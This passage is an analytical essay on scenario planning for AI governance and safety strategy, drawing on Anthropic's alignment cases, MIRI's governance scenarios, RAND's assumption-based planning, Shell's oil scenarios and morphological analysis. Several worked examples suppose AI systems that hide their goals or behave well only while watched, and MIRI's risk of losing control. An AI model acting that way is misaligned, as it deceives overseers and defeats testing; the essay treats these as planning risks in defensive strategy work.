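| Government | Seek an international agreement, or act alone | Number of leading actors, political will abroad | Acting alone is enough while every leading developer falls under its laws |

Some decisions don't require all five drivers. The foundation's two choices depend on difficulty, speed and political will, which give eight configurations if each has two values. Adding the other two drivers would raise the number to 32 without changing either choice.

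Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a real case in which a driver reversed a decision. The company trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic also said it generally didn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

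People can dispute any row of the table. For example, someone who thinks safety results hardly ever help capabilities would publish them regardless of the size of anyone's lead. But the two sides would then know which fact they disagree about. The table also doesn't show the point at which a choice flips. A planner can find that only by putting numbers on the outcomes, for example in a payoff table.

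### Strategic parameters and who controls them

Most of these drivers are strategic parameters, a term that Katzke's review for Convergence Analysis took from Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). Maas distinguishes technical parameters, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and whether alignment is feasible; deployment parameters, such as how many and what kinds of actors are developing it; and governance parameters, which cover how well instruments such as treaties or standards would work.

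Two of Maas's examples need care in a scenario set. Maas lists threat models among the technical parameters, but they end in catastrophe, so a planner should use only the beginning of one as a driver, such as whether AI systems learn to hide their goals. The effectiveness of an instrument raises a similar problem for anyone deciding whether to use it. A government considering a testing rule has to ask what the rule's success depends on, such as whether a test can catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching, rather than treat that success as a background condition.

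Maas also defines a key actor as someone whose decisions strongly affect how advanced AI turns out, and a key decision as one that such an actor would find hard to reverse. Releasing a model for anyone to download is a key decision because nobody can recall the copies. The tools that key actors have are called levers. Everyone else can only influence the key actors, and Maas calls the ways of doing so pathways. For example, a foundation cannot stop a release, but it can pay for a test that shows the developer's chief executive why stopping would be wise.

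As Katzke noted, one actor may be able to change a condition that another must treat as fixed. An organisation therefore can't simply borrow another's scenario set. If a government copied the foundation's three drivers, it would be treating its own political will as something outside its control. Control can also be partial. A country negotiating international AI safety standards, for example, has only limited influence over them. In such cases it is prudent to keep the factor as a driver and test the plan under the value the planner doesn't want.

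Researchers often work in the opposite order, describing possible futures before considering decisions. In the research agenda *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis proposes to collect scenarios, select parameters and generate combinations of them, and then evaluate strategies. Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, likewise covers the strategic parameters first, then the actors and their levers, and then the proposals. This order suits a group that writes for many readers, and it may turn up an option that nobody had considered. But it is easier to add parameters than to remove them, and Katzke acknowledges that no single set is correct, because the right one depends on the scope of the work. An organisation with a budget to allocate should probably start from its choices, and then check a general list of parameters for any it has missed.

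### Anthropic's three cases

Some published scenario sets already link futures to choices. A reader can assess each set by checking whether its items describe conditions a plan might face or only name policies.

Anthropic described three cases that differ in how hard alignment is, and what it would do in each. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. The company's safety work would then matter less, and it might turn to helping policymakers with problems such as automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's main task is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the company's task is to warn others.

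All three cases vary the same factor, only one can be true, and together they cover the whole range. Anthropic divided the range further where its own work would change. At the easier end of the intermediate case, it expected to make progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. At the harder end, its best hope might be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. The choice between these two kinds of work is the foundation's second choice in the table, and it shows why it is a good rule to divide a driver at the points where the decision changes.

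One driver is not enough, though. The intermediate case depends on "enough focused work", and how much work researchers can do depends on how long they have. If a problem takes five years to solve and researchers have only three, the situation is close to the pessimistic case in practice. For a "near-pessimistic" world, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress while research continued. No company can do that alone, so this response depends on political will. Katzke adds one of the missing drivers, time, by crossing Anthropic's three cases with three from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five), which gives nine scenarios.

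It may also be hard to tell which case is true. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful system, so good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence of an optimistic world. The company therefore decided to assume it might be in a pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and to spread its research across the cases. That is sensible when planners can't observe the driver in time, but the same limitation makes the three cases more useful for dividing a budget than for deciding when to switch plans.

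Anthropic's position on speed has since changed. In 2023 the company wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. In September 2026 its chief executive called AI's "exponential" growth a warning sign that "we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Amodei (2026) then proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

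The two positions are compatible, since the difficulty of alignment can be outside anyone's control while the risk still depends on how careful people are. But Anthropic used to treat the speed of progress as a condition to prepare for, and its chief executive now wants to change that speed. A planner at the company would therefore have to mark speed in the table as partly a lever.

### MIRI's four scenarios

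The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, believes that superintelligent AI built in the near future would probably cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. It rates each scenario on four risks, two of which appear below, and discusses what it would take for each scenario to succeed.

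| Scenario | What happens | Risk of losing control | Risk of war | Conditions for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Enough political will, and the ability to monitor computing power |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | High | The US keeps its lead, avoids sabotage and theft, controls the system and turns its advantage into a stable order |
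| Light-Touch | Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | Middling | Companies can protect their models, and defences keep up with new weapons |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers deter one another from building dangerous AI | Middling | High | Each side can see and disrupt the other's projects in time |

For the American government, these four scenarios are mostly policies. Barnett and Scher call them strategies as well as scenarios, and they recommend the first and reject the other three. A planner in Washington can't use "US National Project" to test a plan for a national project, because the scenario already assumes that plan. For a foundation or a small country, which has to live with whatever the great powers do, the same four are quite useful as conditions to test a strategy against.

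Even then, the four scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. Barnett and Scher call them illustrative and expect the actual outcome to be a mix of them. One can also lead to another. Sabotage might begin during a national project, and a halt could follow from any of the other three.

The ratings also depend on how hard alignment is, a driver that the set doesn't vary. Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is hard and may take decades. If it turned out to be easy, the national project's risk of losing control would fall, but the risks of war and of one government permanently imposing its rule would remain. Someone who is optimistic about alignment could therefore still reject the project because of those two risks.

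The last column of the table lists the actual drivers. Barnett and Scher ask what preconditions would make each scenario viable, and a planner can treat their answers as drivers and test the four policies against them. For instance, Threat of Sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the project. Tighter security at American companies could therefore make this scenario less viable.

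*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets Barnett and Scher as favouring a halt because it depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions is a poor guide to a policy's chance of success. A policy that needs five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, has about a 33% chance of success (0.8⁵), which is higher than that of a policy that needs only one condition with a 20% chance. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist at present. They ask governments to build an off switch now, with the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and to decide later whether to use it. Someone who doubts that misaligned AI is dangerous might still support this, because the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorism.

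*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* keeps policies and conditions separate from the start. It compares three major plans under different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty, so a reader can see under which conditions one plan becomes better than another. Of the sets discussed here, its structure is the closest to the table of choices and drivers.

### Assumption-based planning

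An organisation that already has a plan can find its drivers by asking which assumptions the plan depends on. Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND turned this into a five-step procedure in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), after helping the American army plan up to 30 years ahead. The army's planners had been extrapolating from trends, which became much less reliable once the Soviet empire collapsed.

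Suppose a foundation started a five-year programme in January 2026. It pays a team to develop tools that detect hidden goals inside AI models, and it plans to give the finished tools to the leading developers in January 2031.

The foundation begins by listing the plan's assumptions and picking out those that Dewar's 2002 book calls load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false. The army's assumption that it would fight alongside allies was not load-bearing, because it could operate in much the same way without them. The army also assumed, without writing it down, that its long-range weapons would work, and its whole doctrine depended on that.

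Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most valuable. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for the real choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each one to be right. The foundation chose five years, which makes sense only if the systems that need the tools will not arrive much before 2031. It chose to give the tools away, which assumes that developers under competitive pressure will use them. It also chose to look inside models, which assumes that hidden goals leave traces a team can learn to read. It should not list "the tools will work" as an assumption, because that is the same as saying the plan will succeed.

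Next, the foundation asks which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false before 2031. People tend to extrapolate from the news when they do this. To prevent that, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess the army's role. Each expert could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The exercise ran for three rounds, which 14 of the experts completed, and the questions showed which changes they thought could overturn the army's plans. Someone waking in 2031 to judge the foundation's programme might ask whether AI systems now do most AI research, or whether governments have halted development. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better than insiders at identifying vulnerable assumptions. Suppose the foundation concludes that all three of its assumptions are vulnerable.

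It then chooses signposts for them. A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake, and few events are both. The RAND team considered a world in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and found that even several UN interventions in a row would not show conclusively whether that world had arrived. They recommended treating each event as evidence for or against, and judging how much evidence is enough.

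The first signpost for the foundation's timetable came within a year. On 5 November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. The programme then had 50 months left. If the whole field had doubled its speed and kept it up, the systems the foundation expected in January 2031 would arrive in 25 months, in December 2028, before the foundation had finished its tools.

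That condition is very uncertain. The report concerns one company, and faster development there need not mean equally fast progress everywhere. The foundation could decide in advance to abandon the 2031 date if outside assessors find a similar acceleration at a second leading developer. It can't measure this itself, but outside organisations can. METR, which evaluates AI models, has assessed the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. METR has also warned that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so this signpost may become less clear as it becomes more important.

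The last two steps are to find shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true or occasionally to make it fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. The foundation could try to shape the speed of progress by supporting legislation of the kind Amodei wants. To find hedges, it would imagine that it is December 2028, with powerful systems arriving and the tools half built, and ask what it wishes it had done in 2026. It might wish it had released usable parts of the tools every year, kept a quarter of its budget uncommitted, or helped to build an off switch.

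The foundation can't do all of this at once, so Dewar and colleagues propose three questions about timing: how soon could the assumption fail, how much warning would there be, and how long does the action take? Moving money to shorter projects might take three months, so the foundation can wait for a second signpost. Training new specialists might take three years, longer than the 25 months it may have, so it should start now. When a warning is unlikely, the foundation can wait only if it could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails. A system that hides its goals may give no warning, which is a strong reason to prepare for that case early.

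The evidence that the procedure works is thin and comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later described a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the downturn came before the company had finished. The method also starts from an existing plan, so the foundation can learn how its programme might fail, but not whether the money would have done more good in a campaign for a slowdown. It still needs the table of choices to compare the two.

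A plan's vulnerable assumptions can also serve as the drivers of a scenario set. The RAND team built four imagined worlds, each around one failed assumption. These worlds are relevant to the plan, but a planner shouldn't treat them as mutually exclusive, because several assumptions can fail at once. A better approach is to make each assumption a driver with two values, holds and fails. The foundation's three vulnerable assumptions then give eight configurations, few enough to examine by hand. A planner with a computer model of the plan could use scenario discovery to search thousands. If only the timetable fails, the foundation can save much of the programme by releasing partial tools in 2028. If developers also refuse to use the tools, early release achieves little, and the foundation would need a law that requires developers to run the tests.

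## Building scenarios from a few driving forces, as Shell does

An organisation that doesn't yet have a plan to analyse can start by asking which few forces will do most to change the world around it. Shell made this approach famous, although Wack, who led the work there, thought most companies did it badly. He complained in 1985 that most scenarios "merely quantify alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel ten years later. Managers already know the price could go either way. They need to understand what would push it up or down, so that they can judge which way things are moving. Two AI scenarios called "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2045" have the same weakness if they don't explain why AGI arrives earlier in one than in the other.

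### Predetermined elements and the oil crisis

Such first-generation scenarios included Wack's French grid and the four futures that Shell's planners showed top management in 1971: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. These futures were consistent and wide-ranging, but the managers could do nothing with them. Wack did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly staked $5 million or $50 million on a field that might be dry. But in exploration they could rely on geological theories and similar rock formations, and the scenarios gave them no comparable guide.

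Wack wanted "decision scenarios", which explain the forces behind events well enough to change how managers think their business works. To build them, the planners first had to separate uncertainties from predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, there will be a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. In AI, a company's past release of a powerful model for download is a predetermined element, so a planner should assume in every scenario that people can still use the model.

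Shell's planners found their most important predetermined element by asking what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, and from then on it would gain more by raising prices than by pumping faster. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income, and inflation would erode money in the bank but not oil in the ground. When the planners sorted the producers by their reserves and their ability to spend the revenue, they found none that had plenty of both. So whatever its government thought of the West, no country had both the means and the motive to pump as much as the world wished to buy, which most forecasts assumed producers would do.

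In 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply fell short around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether companies solved the problem, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. In the other, there was enough oil. The planners thought this second family implausible and used it to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of its scenarios, which they called "three miracles", needed huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident while the industry had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of finding enough oil, but thought it very unlikely that all would.

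An AI developer could use the same technique. Managers who believe that existing safety methods are good enough could write the scenario in which they are right and list everything that has to go well. They might find that they have to catch every dangerous goal in testing, keep the model from being stolen, and stay ahead of every less careful rival.

Even so, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. So in 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain and only its date and size as unknown. They told each part of the company what it stood to lose: the exploration business would lose most of its concessions, and the refiners would be in a slow-growing industry. The planners also kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo began in October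 1973.

### How much the scenarios helped Shell

Much of this story comes from Wack, who had reason to think well of the method, and other accounts are more mixed. strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* credits the scenarios with helping Shell rise from a weak position in the late 1960s to being one of the industry's two leaders, but adds that the company ignored many of their later warnings. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, also considers the scenarios a "huge advantage" in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, but reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. According to strategy+business, the planners were warning at about this time of prices as high as $10, and the actual price reached $13 by 1975. On either account, the planners were right about the direction and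 cause of the price rise but underestimated its size.

The scenarios could also lead Shell into bad investments. The 1971 work had suggested that higher oil prices would help coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jefferson traces the purchase to the scenario work and notes that some people had already raised the problem of long construction times in 1971. Shell had examined each oil producer's interests and limits, but it seems to have assumed that a high oil price would make the reactor profitable without examining the steps between as carefully.

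The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operations much, and regards the method mainly as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull (2022) disagrees in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, because Wack's papers show that the work did influence the company. British government archives suggest that it also indirectly influenced how Edward Heath's government responded to the crisis. But Turnbull notes that other companies were also warning governments about shortages, so Shell's foresight was less unusual than the legend suggests.

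Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell also used scenarios to answer OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, and the Club of Rome, a group concerned about the limits to growth. Both described oil as a limited resource. A scenario set can serve this purpose and still be honest, but readers should check who published it and what that organisation wanted others to believe, including when the publisher is an AI company.

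Nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios, but the case does show that close study of a few actors can reveal a coming change that trend lines miss. It provides much less support for the short workshops that later adopted Shell's name. Napier Collyns, one of Wack's former colleagues, has made the same complaint about them, saying that the original insights took years of research and many revisions.

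### The intuitive-logics procedure

Consultants turned Shell's practice into a workshop method known as intuitive logics. Its best-known form is a grid with one uncertain driver on each axis, which gives four scenarios. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) calls the grid the default technique for consultants and organisations, and credits it to Wack. The attribution is slightly unfair, because Wack's article describes his own grid of futures as an early mistake, and the grid that did help him sorted countries.

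*Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) sets out the standard procedure in eight stages. Suppose a non-profit laboratory has invented a training method that makes hidden goals in AI models easier to detect. The method also cuts the cost of training by a fifth, so it helps people build more capable systems as well as safer ones.

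The laboratory begins with a focal question and an end date. It asks whether, until 2030, it should publish such methods or give them only to the most careful of the leading developers. "What is the future of AI?" would be a poor focal question because no answer to it would settle what the laboratory should do.

Next, the participants list the driving forces that could affect the answer. They work alone at first, writing each force on a card, and then compare cards. *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006) suggests looking for social, economic, political and technological forces. The laboratory's cards might include the price of chips, investors' patience, export controls, and the lead that the most careful developer holds over its rivals. The group puts related cards together and names each cluster. The first three of these forces, for example, all affect how many developers can afford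 to build the most capable systems.

For each cluster, the group chooses two extreme but plausible values for 2030. There might be three or twelve leading developers, and the careful developer's lead might be two or twelve months. The group does not vary anything predetermined. The laboratory has already measured how its method affects training costs, so every scenario includes that effect.

The participants then chart the clusters by their impact on the focal question and their predictability. They pick the two that have the most impact and are hardest to predict, in this case the number of developers and the careful developer's lead.

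These two drivers give four combinations, and the group writes a causal story for each. For example, chips might become so expensive that only three companies can afford them, and the most careful company might be a year ahead. If that company publishes, both rivals train more cheaply and begin to catch up, so the leader shortens its tests to stay in front. Each step leads to the next, so a critic can challenge any one of them, perhaps by arguing that the leader's board would never allow shorter tests.

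| Leading developers in 2030 | Careful developer's lead | If the laboratory publishes | If only the careful developer gets the method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Twelve months | Rivals close the gap and the leader cuts its tests | The leader keeps its time for testing | Restrict |
| Three | Two months | Rivals can detect hidden goals, but cheaper training attracts new developers | Two rivals release similar systems without the method | Give it to all three in confidence |
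| Twelve | Two months | All twelve can detect hidden goals, and there is little lead to lose | Eleven developers go without it | Publish |
| Twelve | Twelve months | Eleven more can detect hidden goals, but the leader loses part of its lead | The leader keeps its lead, but the others are unprepared when they catch up | Restrict now, publish after nine months |

The last stage is working out the implications. In two of the four scenarios, the laboratory's best choice is an option it had not considered at the start. Wack saw creating new options as the real purpose of the exercise, in a 1982 remark that *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes. The laboratory can also choose a signpost. For instance, it could start preparing to publish if more than five developers come within six months of the best model.

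Wright and colleagues describe an extension for comparing options. The group ranks every combination of option and scenario against each of its objectives, then adds up the ranks. This is quick, but it gives every scenario the same weight, so a scenario that hardly anyone expects can determine the result.

A group can also work inductively, without axes, by starting with events and following their consequences. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the story branches at important events. For example, the story in a Dutch study of European energy branched on whether oil production peaked and whether the world reached a new climate agreement. The laboratory's story might branch in 2027 on whether a thief steals a method the laboratory has shared in confidence, and in 2028 on whether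 a government restricts publication.

Branching makes the causes easy to follow, but the order of events is often hard to decide. If the government acts before the theft, the laboratory may never get the chance to share the method. Dammers and colleagues also warn that the scenarios can become little more than reactions to one or two events.

### AI sets with one driver, and RAND's eight futures

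Some AI scenario sets use only one driver. Korinek's three timelines, which Katzke crossed with Anthropic's cases, vary whether and when machines will be able to do all the work that people do. Korinek wanted to know what would happen to output and wages, which depend heavily on timing. A labour ministry could use the set to decide how quickly it needs a new way of supporting people without jobs. But Korinek does not vary who owns or controls the machines or how hard they are to align, and in effect assumes that they do the work they are given.

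The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published four trajectories for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up. The trajectories are easy to tell apart and cover the whole range of speeds, but they do not vary the number of developers, government rules or the difficulty of alignment. Someone choosing between plans whose value depends on those factors would have to add them.

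RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) arranges eight futures by how centralised AGI development is and by which countries gain or lose power as a result. Centralisation is a driver, but the balance of power is an outcome. An American official can use the set to think about what centralisation might lead to, but can't test a plan to increase American power by assuming that the United States gains power. The set also has no separate axis for the speed of progress or the difficulty of alignment, so these can change from one future to the next and readers can't isolate their effects.

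One driver is enough if only one fact could reverse the decision. A second axis would then just add work. The laboratory's publication policy needs at least two drivers because the number of developers and the size of the lead can favor opposite choices.

### Objections to the two-axis grid

Choosing two drivers can hide a third that matters just as much. All of the laboratory's restricted options depend on the recipients keeping the method secret. If the least honest developers can steal it within weeks, restriction only keeps it from the others. Security is not on the grid, but weak security might make publishing the better choice in all four scenarios, including the three where the laboratory would otherwise restrict the method.

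Defenders of the grid reply that the stories can include whatever the axes leave out. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) tells users to bring other drivers into the narrative for each quadrant. This helps, but it can mislead. If theft occurs in the story with three developers and not in the story with twelve, nobody can tell whether the theft or the number of developers made the difference. Dammers and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that change the policy and the driving forces together. The laboratory can avoid this problem by adding the same theft to all four stories and checking whether its choice changes.

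Using only a few driving forces is also practical. Dammers and colleagues usually limit their studies to the five to seven strongest because each extra force adds complexity and explains less. That is still more than two, and planners who want to combine that many systematically can use morphological analysis.

Another objection is that the two drivers may be connected. A year's lead is less likely if twelve companies can build the most capable systems. Suppose the laboratory thinks three developers and twelve are equally likely, and puts the chance of a long lead at 60% with three and 10% with twelve. The overall chance of a long lead is then 35%. If the laboratory treated the drivers as independent, it would put the chance of twelve developers and a long lead at 17.5% (0.5 × 0.35). The correct figure is 5% (0.5 × 0.1), so the laboratory could spend far too much time preparing for a delayed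 publication.

The textbook procedure has a remedy for when a team finds one of the four combinations implausible. According to Roth and colleagues, Wright and Cairns advise the team to merge the two drivers into one and bring in the next on the list. The laboratory could merge the number of developers and the lead into a single driver, industry concentration, and use the free axis for security. This seems a good exchange, because the laboratory would lose a scenario it considers unlikely and gain a driver that can reverse its choice. Roth and colleagues object that the third driver merely replaces one of the others, so the set still has only two. The rule also doesn't help when the drivers are more weakly connected, so that all four combinations are plausible but some are much more likely than others.

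Roth and colleagues add that the two ends of an axis often don't cover every possibility. In a published grid on digital technology, for example, one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to a government that actively builds new systems. The grid omits socialist central planning, which lies beyond the active end. Roth and colleagues would replace each axis with two yes-or-no distinctions, such as laissez-faire or not and active or not. Two axes then become four distinctions with 16 combinations, some of which may make little sense. It is often simpler to set a threshold, such as five developers, though scenarios written about three and twelve developers may fit a world with six poorly.

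The standard ranking can also favour the wrong drivers. Workshop participants give high scores to the forces that would change the world most, such as a war between the United States and China. Such a war might not change the laboratory's choice, while the quality of one company's security could reverse it.

Wright and colleagues discuss a "backwards logic" method that ties scenarios more closely to the decision. The group starts with the organisation's objectives, imagines extreme success and failure in each, and looks for what could cause them. For the laboratory, one extreme failure might be that nobody uses its methods. The group can find dangers this way that a list of familiar trends would miss, but it still has to check whether each cause would change its choice.

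Planners disagree about what the axes are for. In a 2006 study of Dutch scenario teams, Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt found that the axes did not always have the role described in textbooks. Some people treated them as the structure from which to build the scenarios, while others used them as temporary scaffolding or to present the results. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) likewise found two interpretations within the intuitive-logics tradition itself, and argued that planners should choose between them openly. Someone judging a published grid should therefore check whether the axes came before the stories, because a story's position on axes added afterwards is weak evidence of what caused its events.

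Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, argue that when workshops build causal stories, they concentrate too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, whatever sets a change in motion. In the laboratory's story, the leader cuts its tests when a rival catches up, so the rival's progress is the efficient cause. But the leader also cuts its tests because its investors want market share, tests use scarce chips, and no law sets a minimum. Each of these causes suggests a different remedy, and a group that considered only the rival would miss those remedies.

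Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, recommend giving history a larger part in scenario building. The laboratory could ask how long earlier technological leads lasted and what ended them. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped shorten it. One case can't establish how long an AI lead would last, but this one might have persuaded the participants to put security on the grid.

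### Shell's 2025 and 2026 scenarios

AI now plays a large part in Shell's scenarios. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) added Surge, in which AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of growth, and revised two older scenarios, Archipelagos and Horizon, for a world that uses AI. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) kept all three and updated Archipelagos.

| Scenario | Starting point | Net-zero CO₂ emissions | Warming by 2100 |
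|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | People welcome AI, which raises growth and the demand for energy | 2080 | 2°C |
| Archipelagos | Countries put national security first, and trade disputes slow growth | First half of the 22nd century | About 2.5°C |
| Horizon | The world meets its climate target | 2050 | Below 1.5°C, after levelling off at about 1.7°C |

Surge and Archipelagos are exploratory. Wood (2025) sets out the first steps of Surge in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a presentation for Shell. A country's output equals output per worker multiplied by the number of workers. In the scenario, AI raises output per worker but displaces some workers. If output per worker rose by 10% and 4% of workers lost their jobs for good, total output would still grow by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). These figures are only illustrative, and a sceptic could argue that AI would displace more people. If it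 displaced 10% of workers with the same gain in output per worker, total output would fall by 1%.

In Shell's account of the 2026 set, Surge ends up cooler than Archipelagos despite its faster growth. That growth raises the demand for oil and gas at first, but a richer world cares more about the environment, and large technology companies build their own energy equipment and pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The steps about technology companies are probably the most doubtful, because they depend so much on the companies' willingness to pay, but Shell at least states them explicitly.

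Horizon is normative and works back from the climate target. Shell says Horizon's assumptions are technically possible but not necessarily plausible. In the 2026 update, Shell assumed slower growth and less support for new low-carbon technology in Archipelagos, and that scenario's warming by 2100 rose from 2.2°C to 2.5°C. Similar changes in Horizon would make the target harder to reach but wouldn't raise the temperature, because Shell fixed the target in advance. Treating the three temperatures as forecasts, or averaging them, would mix two results with a target.

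Even the two exploratory scenarios are hard to compare. AI does more for growth in Surge than in Archipelagos, but trade and support for new technology also differ, so a reader cannot tell how much of the half-degree gap comes from AI. Separating its effect would require more scenarios, such as an AI boom in a world of closed borders. The set can still inform a decision where its scenarios diverge. Demand for liquefied natural gas is similar in all three until the end of the decade, then differs. The choice of scenario therefore matters little to an investor whose gas terminal would pay for itself by 2030, but it does matter to one who needs customers until 2045.

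The set is of little use for choosing an alignment strategy, because Shell varies how much AI contributes to growth but not how hard AI systems are to control. A government could use the Surge scenario to plan power stations for data centres. But it would need at least one scenario in which AI systems are hard to control to decide whether developers should test their systems longer before connecting them to the electricity grid.

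## Combining many drivers, as defence planners do

The laboratory deciding whether to publish its training method had to leave security off its two-axis grid, even though weak security could reverse its choice. With morphological analysis, it can include as many drivers as it needs. The laboratory lists every combination of the drivers' values, deletes those that could not happen, and writes scenarios for a few of the rest. The method suits defence planners, who must consider many drivers but can quantify only a few.

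### The procedure, worked by hand

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018) sets out five steps that come from Zwicky. The laboratory first states its question as exactly as it can: who should have the method between now and 2030? It then chooses drivers that could change the answer and gives each a set of values. The values have to be exclusive, so that only one can be true, and exhaustive, so that one of them must be. The earlier grid's values of "three" and "twelve" leading developers were exclusive but not exhaustive, since there might be seven.

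| Driver | Values in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Number of leading developers (those within a year of the best model) | One; two to five; six or more |
| Lead of the most careful leading developer over its nearest rival | Long (six months or more); short (less than that, or none) |
| Security | Strong (developers can keep a method secret); weak (they cannot) |
| Existing tests for hidden goals | They catch most hidden goals; they miss many |

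The third step is to list the configurations. If there are n drivers with v₁, v₂, … vₙ values, then

configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

which for the laboratory is 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24.

Next, the laboratory takes each pair of values from different drivers and asks whether both could be true in the same future. The number of these judgements is

pair judgements = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every pair of drivers i and j

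The number of developers has three values and forms a pair with each of the other three drivers, which makes 3 × (3 × 2) = 18 judgements. The other drivers form three pairs among themselves, which adds 3 × (2 × 2) = 12. The total of 30 is more than the number of configurations, so the laboratory could read through all 24 instead. Judging pairs saves work when there are more drivers. Ten drivers with four values each give 1,048,576 configurations but only 720 pairs of values.

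The laboratory finds two incompatible pairs. A single leading developer cannot have a short lead, because by definition every rival is more than a year behind it. The laboratory also judges that a long lead could not last under weak security, because rivals would steal the leader's methods and catch up. The pair "one developer, short lead" occurs in four configurations and "long lead, weak security" in six. No configuration contains both pairs, so 24 − 4 − 6 = 14 remain.

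| Leading developers | Lead | Security | Best choice if existing tests miss hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Long | Strong | Give the method to the careful developer |
| Two to five | Long | Strong | Give it to the careful developer |
| Two to five | Short | Strong | Give it to all of them in confidence |
| Two to five | Short | Weak | Publish, since thieves would get it anyway |
| Six or more | Long | Strong | Give it to the careful developer now and publish later |
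| Six or more | Short | Strong | Publish |
| Six or more | Short | Weak | Publish |

Each row covers two configurations, because existing tests may either catch hidden goals or miss them. If the tests catch hidden goals, the laboratory should keep the method to itself in all seven rows, since releasing it would make training cheaper and add little safety. The fifth step is to choose which of the 14 configurations to turn into scenarios.

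### Logical, empirical and normative exclusions

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, divides the reasons for calling a pair incompatible into logical, empirical and normative ones.

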